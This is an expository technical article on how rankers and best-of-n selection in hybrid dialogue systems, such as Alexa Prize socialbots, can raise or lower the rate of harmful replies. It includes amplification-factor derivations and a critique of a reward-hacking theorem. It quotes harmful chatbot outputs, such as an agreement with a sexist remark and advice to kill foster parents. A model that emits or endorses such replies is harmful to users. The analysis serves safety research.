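# How candidate selection in hybrid dialogue systems lets rare harmful responses through

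## How a hybrid dialogue system chooses its reply

A hybrid dialogue system is a program that prepares several possible replies to each message, using different methods, and sends the user one of them. Each possible reply is a candidate, and the candidates for one turn make up the pool. Components called generators produce the candidates by filling in a written template, looking up existing text or composing new text with a neural network. A ranker scores the candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Many of these systems also have filters, which are classifiers or word lists that remove candidates flagged as unsafe, and a few fallback responses for turns when no acceptable candidate is left.

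Users see only the reply the system selects, so how often they receive harmful replies depends on the selection as well as on the generators. A system can produce an offensive candidate at every turn without users ever seeing one, as long as the ranker or a filter rejects it each time. Another system might produce such a candidate only once in ten thousand turns but send it whenever it appears.

Much of the public information about this design comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition announced by Amazon in 2016. University teams built "socialbots", programs for open-ended small talk, and Alexa customers talked to one at random and rated it from one to five stars. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's overview of the first year, reports more than 40,000 hours of conversation. The teams also published detailed accounts of their generators and rankers.

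### Why teams mixed their sources

Templates are the most predictable source of replies. A developer has written the sentence in advance, so it reads well, and when it goes wrong someone can find the rule responsible and fix it. But templates are hard to extend to everything a user might say. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) point out in *Viola* that each new topic or user intent takes more manual work, while an open conversation can turn to any topic.

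Retrieval widens the range of possible replies with little effort, because the text already exists. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Amazon's overview of the second Alexa Prize competition, reports that the team behind the socialbot Alana collected posts from popular Reddit forums and searched them for the nouns in the user's message. But a retrieved sentence was written for another conversation, so it may fit the current one poorly.

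A neural generator composes a reply to whatever the user has just said, even if nobody planned for it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), on Microsoft's companion chatbot, describes retrieval and neural generation as complementary, because retrieval gives high-quality replies on popular topics and the generator covers the rest. Neural generators in those years tended to repeat themselves, contradict themselves or drift into nonsense.

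Ram and colleagues describe two ways of combining the sources. In a waterfall, the system tries the rules first, then retrieval, then neural generation, and stops at the first source that produces a reply. In an ensemble, the sources run in parallel, and the system needs a ranker to choose among their replies.

### One message through MILABOT

MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 competition, was an ensemble with 22 response models, as its authors called their generators. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, print the pool for a turn on which the system had asked for the user's favorite movie and the user answered "star wars movie". It holds thirteen candidates, among them these:

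| Generator | Method | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Alicebot | Template | "What did you like about the robots in that movie?" |
| Elizabot | Template | "How does that make you feel?" |
| BoWEscapePlan | One of 35 stock phrases | "I don't have an answer for this." |
| BoWFactGenerator | Retrieval from about 2,500 facts | The telephone dialing code for Antarctica |
| DualEncoderRedditNews | Retrieval from Reddit | "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby." |
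| GRUQuestionGenerator | Neural generation | "how about your New York City?" |

The Alicebot question is a good reply. Most of the other candidates are merely useless, but the Reddit line is a flirtatious remark to a stranger of unknown age. Only the selection step can keep it from reaching the user.

That selection ran as follows. Amazon's speech recognition transcribed the user's words, and if its confidence was too low MILABOT asked the user to repeat them. Otherwise the response models produced their candidates. The system then looked for a priority response, meaning one that goes out without any comparison with the rest. If the user asked for the bot's name, for instance, the reply "I am an Alexa Prize socialbot" took precedence over everything else, and a fixed ordering of the models settled any tie between priority responses. Only when the pool held no priority response did a learned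 selection policy choose. In its simplest form the policy picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{k}\; Q_\theta(h_t, a_t^{k}),$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th candidate, and $Q_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the total reward the conversation will bring if the system sends that candidate. The team trained its scoring models on crowdsourced labels and real users' conversations. The input was a list of 1,458 features, including word overlap with the user's message and the identity of the model that had produced the candidate.

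Serban and colleagues also describe policies that draw the reply at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t^{k} \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{f_\theta(h_t, a_t^{k})/\lambda}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_\theta(h_t, a_t^{j})/\lambda}}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the score and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the system sends the lower-scoring one 27% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 2% of the time at $\lambda = 0.25$. A harmful candidate can therefore reach the user under this kind of policy even if it is never ranked first.

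Some of MILABOT's models narrowed down their own candidates before the ranker chose a reply. Several retrieval models fetched ten, twenty or fifty passages, scored them and passed on only the best. The neural question generator wrote two questions and kept the more likely one. The scores used in these earlier selections, such as similarity to the conversation so far, measured something different from the ranker's score.

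### Viola: filter first, then rank

Four years later, Viola, from the University of Southern California, relied much more on neural generators. Cho and colleagues give an example from a conversation they had with it themselves, in which the user mentions going to Las Vegas at the weekend.

Viola also starts with speech recognition. One component checks whether the user wants to stop. Others restore punctuation, pick out names and topics, classify what the user is trying to do, and fetch related facts from a database that the team's software refreshed daily. If the classifier is confident that a template fits, Viola uses it directly. On most turns the classifier is not confident, and Viola runs all the available generators: several neural dialogue models, some of which take retrieved facts as extra input, and templates filled from the database.

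Guardrails then remove candidates that repeat earlier replies, contain offensive text, loop on a phrase, or say something only a human could, such as having just bought groceries. The ranker, a neural network called a poly-encoder, scores the rest. It uses one network to convert the conversation into several vectors and another to convert each candidate into a single vector. The candidate's vector determines how much weight each conversation vector gets when they are combined. The candidate's score is the dot product of its vector and that weighted combination.

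For the Las Vegas message, the system chose a reply from BlenderBot, a neural model from Facebook. The reply included the sentence "I've never been to Vegas, but I've always wanted to go."

The pool of candidates behind a reply like this was small and of mixed quality. When Cho and colleagues collected training data for the ranker, they labeled 59,339 candidates from 8,288 turns, about seven a turn, and judged 48% of them bad. They used "bad" to mean unsuitable in the context, a far wider class than harmful. Some turns had no good candidate at all. The pool also varied by chance, because Viola called one of its neural generators five times in parallel, got different text from each call, and used only what came back within a second. A user who repeated the same message could therefore get a reply chosen from a different set of candidates, so one test with an acceptable reply is weak evidence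 that the same message won't occasionally get a bad one.

### What counts as a harmful reply

BlenderBot's remark about Las Vegas is friendly, but only a human could truthfully say it. Whether that makes it harmful depends on how harm is defined. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) divides the safety problems of conversational systems into three kinds.

The first is the instigator effect, in which the system itself produces the harmful content. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after it posted abuse. A less dramatic case comes from the Alexa Prize, where Alana read out part of a news article containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead." The system had correctly retrieved real news text, but the sentence was inappropriate for any child listening.

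In the yea-sayer effect, the user says something harmful and the system agrees or otherwise responds badly. Dinan and colleagues cite a test of another Microsoft chatbot, Zo, in which the user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work and Zo answered "Heck women".

The impostor effect occurs when a system gives a false impression of what it is or can do. In the more dangerous form, the system appears to give expert advice it isn't competent to give. Dinan and colleagues reproduce an exchange from a study in which a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking until ten was safe. The researchers who ran the study rated the potential harm as death. In the milder form, the system hides or blurs the fact that it is not human. The Las Vegas reply is closer to the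 milder form, although Alexa Prize users knew they were talking to a machine.

"Heck women" is rude on its own, but "I agree" can be just as harmful after the wrong message, and a component that reads only the candidate reply cannot detect that harm. Harm also differs from low quality. The dialing code for Antarctica is a terrible answer to a question about movies but hurts nobody, while confident medical advice can be harmful even when it is fluent, relevant and engaging. An improvement in the average reply therefore doesn't show that a ranker removes the dangerous ones.

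In 2017, Amazon monitored socialbots mainly for instigator harms. Ram and colleagues list profanity, sexual content, racial offense, hate speech, insults and violence, and describe a system that took a socialbot offline when it produced something profane or offensive. They report that such incidents stayed infrequent. This is reassuring about swearing, but it is little evidence of how often socialbots agreed with bigoted users or gave bad advice about painkillers.

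### From hand-written flows to ranked language models

The oldest chatbots did not need a ranker. ELIZA, from the 1960s, matched the user's sentence against patterns and turned it into a question. MILABOT later included a version of ELIZA as one of its 22 generators.

Teams that ran many generators at once chose among the candidate replies in different ways. Some wrote rules, while others trained a model on user ratings or existing conversations. In 2017, Alana combined a learned ranker with a hand-built one. Its candidates came from rule-based bots and from retrieval over news and Wikipedia. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) notes that the rule-based bots also had to handle profanity and requests for medical, financial or legal advice. In the 2018 competition, the teams behind SlugBot and Eve scored candidates on hand-picked features such as length, coherence and whether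 the bot had already said the same thing.

Dialogue systems kept using templates despite the enthusiasm for neural networks. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis, found that neural generation was promising but needed more work, and that most systems used templates alongside it. *CASPR* (2021) describes a socialbot that stored a priority list of generators for each topic and intent, and used a neural ranker only as a fallback. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which combined neural generation with hand-written dialogue, came second of nine in the fourth competition with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5.

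Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) write in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Amazon's overview of the fifth competition, that for the first time socialbots performed well with little or no hand-written dialogue. All nine teams used large language models, but many still ran several competing generators on each message, and choosing among them remained a problem.

HokieBot, from Virginia Tech, shows what that choice had become. Shen, Qi and colleagues, in *HOKIEBOT*, describe a pool with retrieved facts and news, two sizes of BlenderBot, Amazon's own language model and a version of Alpaca, a small open model. Filters removed offensive, contradictory and repetitive candidates. Three separate rankers scored the rest, and the system added up their scores together with a correction for the source:

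$$S = s_{\text{BERT}} + s_{\text{UniEval}} + s_{\text{InstructEval}} + b_{\text{source}}.$$

The team set the corrections by hand after it noticed that the rankers scored the two models that often gave better replies too low. BlenderBot got a bonus of 0.15, and an older neural generator called NRG got a penalty of 0.25. So the rankers had to score an NRG candidate more than 0.40 above BlenderBot's before the user would hear it, regardless of what either reply said.

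*From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*, by Lins, Reddy and colleagues, describes the opposite approach in NAM, the Stevens Institute's socialbot. The team dropped the rules that decided which generators should run, ran them all and used rankers to choose among the candidates. In around 30% of cases, the ranker that Amazon supplied missed the best candidate or scored candidates inaccurately, so the team added a second ranker trained on feedback from Reddit.

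NAM finished second. The winner, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards*, was GauchoChat from the University of California, Santa Barbara. GauchoChat made its choice before generating a reply. Johnston and colleagues explain that a small model picked one of 20 prepared instructions, such as to share a personal fact or offer support, and a language model then wrote a reply that followed it.

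### Many candidates from one model

A single language model can generate the whole pool. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws $n$ replies from one language model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model predicts how much people would approve of a reply. The replies differ because the language model picks its words partly at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which trained reward models choose among eight replies to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

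MILABOT's final step picks the highest-scoring candidate, which may still be a poor reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the same kind of selection in a small example about choosing training data, with five prompts and four replies to each. The best replies to each prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best replies overall would instead include two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, because even the fifth prompt's best reply scores too low. A dialogue system has to answer every message, so it normally takes the best reply to each one, including the reply that scored 0.6. To reject every candidate when all of them are poor, a system needs a minimum score and a fallback response.

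### Assistants in 2025 and 2026

Few public first-hand accounts appear to exist of deployed assistants that still rank finished replies, and companion apps are especially hard to document. The recent accounts mostly describe systems that select something other than finished replies.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. A large model spends up to three steps looking up records and choosing an action, such as a refund procedure or a transfer to a human. A smaller model then writes one reply, and checks run on the finished text. The system selects among records and actions rather than among candidate replies, and mistakes in that selection still matter. When the previous version chose a reservation to show the user, it chose the right one only 8.3%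 of the time. The new version was right 89.1% of the time, but it found fewer of the reservations it should have shown.

OPPO's assistant Xiaobu, which has over 150 million monthly users, generates candidate sets for a ranker, but the candidates are suggested opening questions for the user to tap, not replies. *InitGen* (2026) reports that the ranker's scores also help weight the generator's training examples, so the ranker influences which candidates are generated as well as which one it selects.

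*Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025) describes the recent research system most similar to the Alexa Prize design. The system sorts its candidates into four categories with a fixed order of preference. A language model acts as the ranker and judges whether each candidate would seem abrupt. The system sends the best acceptable candidate from the first category, called key utterances, and moves to the next category only if no candidate in the current one is acceptable. The last category is a "safe candidate".

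## When picking the top-ranked candidate raises the rate of harm

Sending the top-scoring candidate can make harmful replies more or less common than they are in the pool, depending on where harmful candidates rank and how many candidates there are. A short calculation gives the exact effect when a system draws $n$ candidates independently from one generator, as in best-of-n sampling. Pools that mix templates, retrieved text and neural output are harder to analyze because their candidates come from different distributions.

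### The harm rate of the selected reply

Take one message from a user, and suppose that the generator answers it a very large number of times and the ranker scores every answer. A candidate's percentile $u$ is the share of those answers that score below it. The median answer has $u = 0.5$, and an answer with $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of what the generator writes. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that a candidate at percentile $u$ is harmful. A random candidate is equally likely to land at any percentile, so the pool harm rate is the average of $h$:

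$$p = \int_0^1 h(u)\,du.$$

The system sends whichever of the $n$ candidates has the highest percentile. That highest percentile is below $u$ only when all $n$ candidates fall below $u$, which happens with probability $u^n$ because the draws are independent. The derivative, $n u^{n-1}$, is the density of the winner's percentile. Averaging $h$ with this density gives the harm rate of the replies that users receive:

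$$P(n) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} h(u)\,du.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same maximum of $n$ random draws to calculate how likely best-of-n sampling is to return each possible reply. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the integral for any bounded measure of a reply's quality. Both derivations assume that no two replies have the same score. If some do and the system breaks ties at random, each tied reply counts as having the average harm rate of the replies that share its score.

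The amplification factor is the ratio

$$A(n) = \frac{P(n)}{p}.$$

Selection amplifies harm when $A(n)$ is above 1 and filters it when $A(n)$ is below 1.

The scores affect $P(n)$ only through how they rank the candidates, so doubling every score or adding the same amount to each leaves $P(n)$ unchanged. For example, HokieBot's bonus of 0.15 for BlenderBot's replies would have had no effect if the pool had held only those replies.

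The weight $n u^{n-1}$ is the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of sending a reply from percentile $u$:

| Percentile | $n=2$ | $n=5$ | $n=20$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 90th | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 99th | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.5 | 37 |
| Very top | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

As the number of candidates $n$ grows, harmful responses in the middle of the ranking soon almost never reach the user. Those at the 90th percentile first become more likely to reach the user, with the likelihood peaking at nine or ten candidates. It then falls, because with a hundred candidates something nearly always outscores them. The likelihood keeps growing with $n$ only for harmful responses at the very top of the ranking.

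### How far selection can move the harm rate

With two candidates, the change from the pool harm rate is

$$P(2) - p = \int_0^1 (2u-1)\,h(u)\,du = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U, H),$$

where $U$ is the percentile of a random candidate and $H$ is 1 if that candidate is harmful and 0 if not. The second candidate therefore raises the harm rate exactly when harmful candidates tend to score higher than harmless ones.

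There is a more intuitive way to write this. Call a pair mixed if one candidate is harmful and the other harmless, and let $W$ be the probability that the harmful one scores higher. Both candidates are harmful with probability $p^2$, and the pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, so

$$P(2) - p = p^2 + 2p(1-p)W - p = p(1-p)(2W - 1).$$

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for the chance of picking a correct answer. When harm is rare, the amplification factor at $n=2$ is close to $2W$, so a ranker that puts the harmful candidate first in 30% of mixed pairs cuts the harm rate to about 60% of the pool's.

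For larger $n$, the rate of harmful replies can't exceed $1-(1-p)^n$, the probability that at least one candidate is harmful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same expression, under the name coverage, for the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts at a task is correct. A high value is desirable there because the system is more likely to have a correct answer to choose, but here it means the system is more likely to have a harmful reply it could send.

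A ranker that put every harmful candidate above every harmless one would reach this ceiling. One that did the reverse would send harm only when all $n$ candidates were harmful, so

$$p^n \;\le\; P(n) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

The amplification factor is therefore at most $n$. With a pool harm rate of 0.1% and ten candidates, the output harm rate could be anything from one in $10^{30}$ to just under 1%. Estimating it more closely requires knowing how the ranker scores harmful replies as well as how often the generator produces them.

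As Gui and colleagues point out, the integral also holds for the average over many messages if $h$ is the average of the separate curves. The bounds still hold, but the ceiling can be far too high when harm is concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose the pool harm rate is 0.1% overall, and harmful candidates appear on only 1% of messages. However many candidates the system draws, at most 1% of its replies can be harmful, so the amplification factor cannot exceed 10. If instead every candidate is harmful on one message in a thousand and none is harmful on the rest, the ranker's choice makes no difference and the output rate stays at 0.1%.

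As $n$ grows, the winner comes from an ever thinner slice at the top. At $n = 64$ it comes from the top 1% of the ranking 47% of the time. In the limit, $P(n)$ approaches the harm rate at the very top, which Bayes' rule lets one write as

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(n) = \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)}.$$

Here $L$ is how many times more likely a harmful candidate is than a harmless one to land at the very top of the ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this limit for correct answers, where $L$ is the initial slope of the verifier's ROC curve. That curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. If $p$ is 0.1% and $L$ is 10, the output rate tends to about 1%, roughly ten times the rate in the pool.

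### A ranker that helps at five candidates and hurts at a hundred

Suppose that 0.1% of a generator's replies are harmful. The ranker places 95% of these in the bottom half of the ranking, spread evenly, but wrongly places the other 5% in the top 0.1%.

The bottom half then has a harm rate of $0.95 \times 0.1\% / 0.5 = 0.19\%$, and the top slice has one of $0.05 \times 0.1\% / 0.001 = 5\%$. Putting these into the integral gives

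$$P(n) = 0.0019 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.05 \times \left(1 - 0.999^{\,n}\right).$$

With each added candidate, the first term, which covers harmful responses that the ranker scores low, halves, while the second, which covers harmful responses that it scores as excellent, grows.

| $n$ | Output rate, harm even across all ranks | Output rate, this example | Amplification factor, this example | Highest possible output rate |
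|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 1.0 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.100% | 0.057% | 0.57 | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.100% | 0.031% | 0.31 | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.100% | 0.099% | 0.99 | 1.98% |
| 100 | 0.100% | 0.476% | 4.8 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.100% | 3.16% | 32 | 63% |

Five candidates would be the best choice here, removing more than two thirds of the harm. Viola made that many calls to one of its neural generators. The benefit disappears by about $n = 20$. At $n = 100$, users receive nearly five times as many harmful replies as they would from a random pick, and the rate keeps climbing toward 5% as $n$ grows.

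If harm is independent of the score, $h(u)$ equals $p$ at every percentile and $P(n) = p$ for every $n$. Such a ranker may greatly improve the average reply, but it neither raises nor lowers the rate of harm.

The ranker in the example is decent by most ordinary measures, putting the harmless candidate first in 71% of mixed pairs. The trouble comes from the one in twenty harmful candidates that it scores at the top. If a share $s$ of all harm lies in a thin slice at the top and selection has already eliminated the rest, then $A(n) \approx ns$, as long as $n$ is small enough that most pools contain nothing from that slice. By this rough rule, selection starts to amplify harm at about $n = 1/s$, which is 20 candidates when 5% of the harm is at the top and about 100 when 1% is.

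The rise in harm appears with fewer candidates than results about average quality might suggest. Gui and colleagues prove that if two quality curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, the results of selection differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the quality range. They conclude that a defect there stays essentially invisible until $n$ is near $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 in the example. But with only 100 candidates, the share of harmful replies rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is nearly invisible on a scale from 0% to 100% but is a fivefold increase in harm.

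Tests with few candidates can miss the problem entirely. If the misjudged 5% of the harm in the same example were spread evenly across the top half instead of concentrated in the top 0.1%, the rate of harmful outputs with two candidates would be 0.055%, almost the same as the original 0.057%. With a hundred candidates, it would be 0.01%, compared with 0.476% in the original example.

Dorner and colleagues saw a similar split in practice when they had a small language model answer a school-level math question and used several other models to score the answers. Best-of-$n$ accuracy was almost the same for all the scorers up to three answers, then diverged. They also prove that, when a scorer's accuracy levels off below 100% as $n$ grows, its results up to any fixed $n$ could also have come from a scorer that eventually picks only correct answers or from one that eventually picks only wrong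 ones.

### How many times the harm rate can turn

The worked example has one turning point, at five candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar turning point in average quality. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and used the smaller ones to pick replies. As $n$ grew, the large model's scores for the chosen replies rose and then fell.

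*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about the shape of such curves. It applies to any bounded true reward, meaning the quality that the score is supposed to track. Under best-of-n sampling, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. This gives four regimes: rising, falling, rising then falling, and falling then rising. The theorem covers harm if harmless replies have a true reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, because the expected true reward is then $1 - P(n)$.

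| Regime | True reward as $n$ grows | Harm rate as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Falls |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Falls, then rises |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Rises, then falls |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Rises |

If this held in general, a team could increase $n$ until the harm rate began to rise and know it had found the best setting. HedgeTune, the tuning method the paper builds on the theorem, relies on there being at most one turning point.

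But a ranking with two separate patches of harm breaks the rule. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful in the bottom half of the ranking and between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and none are harmful elsewhere. Then

$$P(n) = 0.01\left(0.5^{\,n} + 0.99^{\,n} - 0.9^{\,n}\right).$$

The harm rate starts at 0.59%, falls to 0.37% at $n = 3$, rises to 0.71% at $n = 25$ and then falls toward zero. It changes direction twice even though the true reward is bounded, as the theorem requires. A few hundred candidates would bring the rate below 0.1%, but a team that stopped testing at $n = 25$ would have concluded that more candidates meant more harm.

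The gap is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues treat $n$ as continuous and differentiate the expected true reward, which for best-of-n gives

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \ln u\right) n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. The term in brackets is negative for low $u$ and positive for high $u$, so its product with the non-negative $r(u)$ changes sign at most once. The proof then appeals to a classical result by which averaging a function with the weights $n u^{n-1}$ cannot add sign changes. That result applies to a fixed function. Here the function itself contains $n$, and the point where it changes sign moves from the 37th percentile at $n = 1$ to the 96th at $n = 25$.

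Gui and colleagues prove a version that survives the example. They ask what one more candidate changes. It matters only if it outscores the best of the first $n$. The chance that the winning percentile jumps from below $u$ to above it is $u^n(1-u)$: all the earlier candidates must be below $u$ and the new one above. Adding up the changes in harm across all the levels the winner might jump past gives

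$$P(n+1) - P(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\,dh(u).$$

Adding candidates changes harm through the slope of $h$, which helps increase harm where $h$ rises with the percentile and helps reduce it where $h$ falls. The weights in this integral don't depend on $h$, so the classical result does apply, and the curve $P(n)$ can't turn more often than $h(u)$ does. If the harm rate never rises with the percentile, extra candidates never increase harm. If $h$ turns once, $P$ turns at most once, and the four regimes are safe to use. In the example with two patches, $h$ falls, rises and falls again, so $P$ can turn at most twice, and both turns occur.

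Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment of this simpler kind. They generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and built an artificial score that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring replies, where a higher score meant a worse reply. The results confirmed a single turn, with true quality rising with $n$ and then falling. Real harm curves may turn more than once, because averaging over messages can add turns even when each message has a simple curve. This could happen if, for instance, harm peaks at one percentile for medical questions and at another for jokes.

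The paper's test for telling the regimes apart has a separate weakness. It uses the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking. In the worked example, the harm rate is flat at 0.19% near the bottom and 5% near the top, so both slopes are zero. The criteria for monotonic improvement and immediate decline both allow zero slopes, but the harm rate falls to a minimum at five candidates and then rises, which fits neither pattern.

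*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a better pair of tests for replies that are either right or wrong. Whether going from one candidate to two raises or lowers the rate of harm depends on which kind of reply usually scores higher when one is harmful and the other harmless. The outcome at large $n$ depends on which kind dominates the highest scores. If harmless replies usually score higher in such pairs but harmful ones dominate the highest scores, selection lowers the rate of harm at first and raises it as $n$ grows. With bell-shaped scores, this happens when harmful replies score lower on average but vary more.

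Yano and colleagues mostly consider limits of 0 and 1, where one kind of reply is eventually selected almost every time. However, the harm rate can rise sharply even when most selected replies are harmless. In the worked example, 95% of the candidates in the top slice are harmless, but the harm rate still approaches fifty times its starting value.

### Rankers that did worse than a random pick

This amplification occurs with real reward models, at least for wrong answers. Gui and colleagues analyzed public data on 13 learned reward models and five tasks, with 32 replies to each prompt. The top-ranked replies were better than average in most of the 65 model-task combinations, but worse in six, all on a set of short Python programming problems.

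Three of these rankers, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, did best at $n = 1$. With these three, picking the top-scoring program out of 32 gave a correct one 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than picking at random. A fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Low general ranking accuracy would have given some warning of these failures, since it predicted them almost as well as the paper's own measure of the top of the ranking.

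Yano and colleagues found the conditions for the same problem in a much larger collection of answers. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a math or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as $n$ grew.

These results make it plausible that a ranker could amplify harmful replies, but none of the experiments measured harm, and the failures they studied were common. If a model gets a third of its programs wrong, there are many wrong programs at every score level, so a few dozen candidates per problem are enough to measure how often the top-ranked ones are wrong. With a harm rate of 0.1%, 32 candidates contain an average of 0.03 harmful ones, so the same analysis would need far more data.

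### Amplified compared with what

The amplification factor compares the selected reply with a random pick from the same pool, which isolates the ranker's effect. People who ask whether a system amplifies harm may have a different baseline in mind, such as the harm rate of a single generator or of a template-only system.

When a single generator draws replies independently, a random pick from a hundred replies is as likely to be harmful as one reply drawn alone, so the first two comparisons give the same result. In the worked example, moving from a plain language model to best-of-100 multiplies the rate of harm by 4.8 in both comparisons.

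In a mixed pool, selection can make harm more common than it is across all candidates but less common than it is among neural replies. Suppose each pool has nine template candidates, all harmless, and one neural candidate that is harmful 1% of the time, so 0.1% of all candidates are harmful. If the ranker picks the neural reply on half of all turns, regardless of whether it is harmful, the output harm rate is 0.5%. That is five times the rate across all candidates and half the rate among neural replies.

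Picking a candidate at random would send the neural reply on one turn in ten, for a harm rate of 0.1%. The hybrid system's rate is 0.5%, so the amplification factor is 5. The neural generator alone would produce harm on 1% of turns, twice the hybrid system's rate. Templates alone would produce none, so compared with them the hybrid system adds five harmful replies per thousand turns, and the ratio is undefined. If the templates were harmful on 0.01% of turns, for example because "I agree" sometimes follows a bigoted remark, the hybrid system's rate would be slightly more than 50 times theirs.

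Someone choosing between two rankers for a fixed pool needs the first comparison, and someone deciding whether to add templates to an existing language model needs the second. A team that already runs a templates-only bot needs the third. If that team switched to the hybrid system, it could truthfully report that the system halves the neural model's harm rate, even though its users would now be getting harmful replies that they never got before.

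## How templates, retrieved text and neural output compete

In best-of-n sampling, one model generates all the candidates, so they tend to fail in similar ways. The sources in a hybrid pool fail differently from one another, and the ranker determines how often each source's output reaches the user.

### Harmless in its original setting

A retrieval system matches words or topics, so it usually can't detect whether a sentence was a joke, a quotation or an answer to a question the user never asked. The user then hears the sentence without the surrounding text that showed readers how to take it.

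In an extreme case reported by Reuters (Dastin, 2018), an Alexa Prize socialbot told a customer in 2017, "Kill your foster parents." The customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website, calling the experience "a whole new level of creepy". According to people familiar with the matter, an investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context.

Another customer heard the Wikipedia entry for masturbation, the leader of the Heriot-Watt University team that built Alana told Reuters. This happened even though the team had added guardrails against risky subjects. Unlike someone who looks up an encyclopedia entry, people near a smart speaker may not have chosen to hear it. In a third incident, a bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which is inoffensive alone but was vulgar in that context. Dastin doesn't identify the source of that text.

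Amazon declined to discuss the specific incidents but called such cases "quite rare", given that millions of customers had talked to the socialbots. The three finalists of 2018 had 1.7 million conversations between August and November alone, so a harmful reply that comes up once in 100,000 conversations would come up about 17 times. That total can't be used to calculate an actual rate of harm, because the foster-parents reply came from the previous year's competition and the few incidents that reached a reporter are not a full count of harmful replies.

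The incidents aren't evidence of amplification either, because Dastin's account does not include the competing candidates or their scores. A ranker may never have scored the Wikipedia entry. According to *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017), Alana used its ranker only when none of five priority bots had an answer.

Milder cases can pass for ordinary small talk. *Alana v2*, by Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, gives sample replies from the Reddit search that the team added to the 2018 version for humor. When a user says "I like sharks", one reply is "martin luther king jr. only gets a day, but sharks get a week." Forum readers would recognize a joke about the television event Shark Week, but someone who hears it from a smart speaker may think the system is belittling a civil rights leader.

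Amazon acknowledges in *AI Tools Let Alexa Prize Participants Focus on Science* that socialbots often draw on forum sites that may include offensive remarks. Word lists catch only some of these remarks because a sentence can be offensive without containing a profanity, as the Heriot-Watt team recalled in FutureScot. Until someone deletes a bad post from the index, every user whose message matches it can get the same reply. A team could read MILABOT's 2,500 facts in advance, but not all of Reddit or a database like Viola's that changes every day.

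### Rare neural outputs and misplaced templates

A neural generator draws each word from a probability distribution, which gives a vast number of possible sentences some small chance of appearing. Its harmful outputs are therefore spread across many different sentences, each very unlikely. If a thousand harmful sentences each have a one-in-ten-million chance of being drawn, one candidate in 10,000 will be harmful on average. Over a million turns, a system would produce about 100 harmful candidates if it drew one candidate per turn, and about 500 if it drew five. Blocking any one of those sentences would barely change the total.

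How harmful a neural model's rare responses are depends partly on its training data. Papaioannou and colleagues found that an early neural model for Alana, trained on Twitter, produced responses that were interesting and mostly grammatical but often offensive. They switched to about 21,000 short Reddit exchanges, cleaned of profanity, but ran out of time to deploy the final version.

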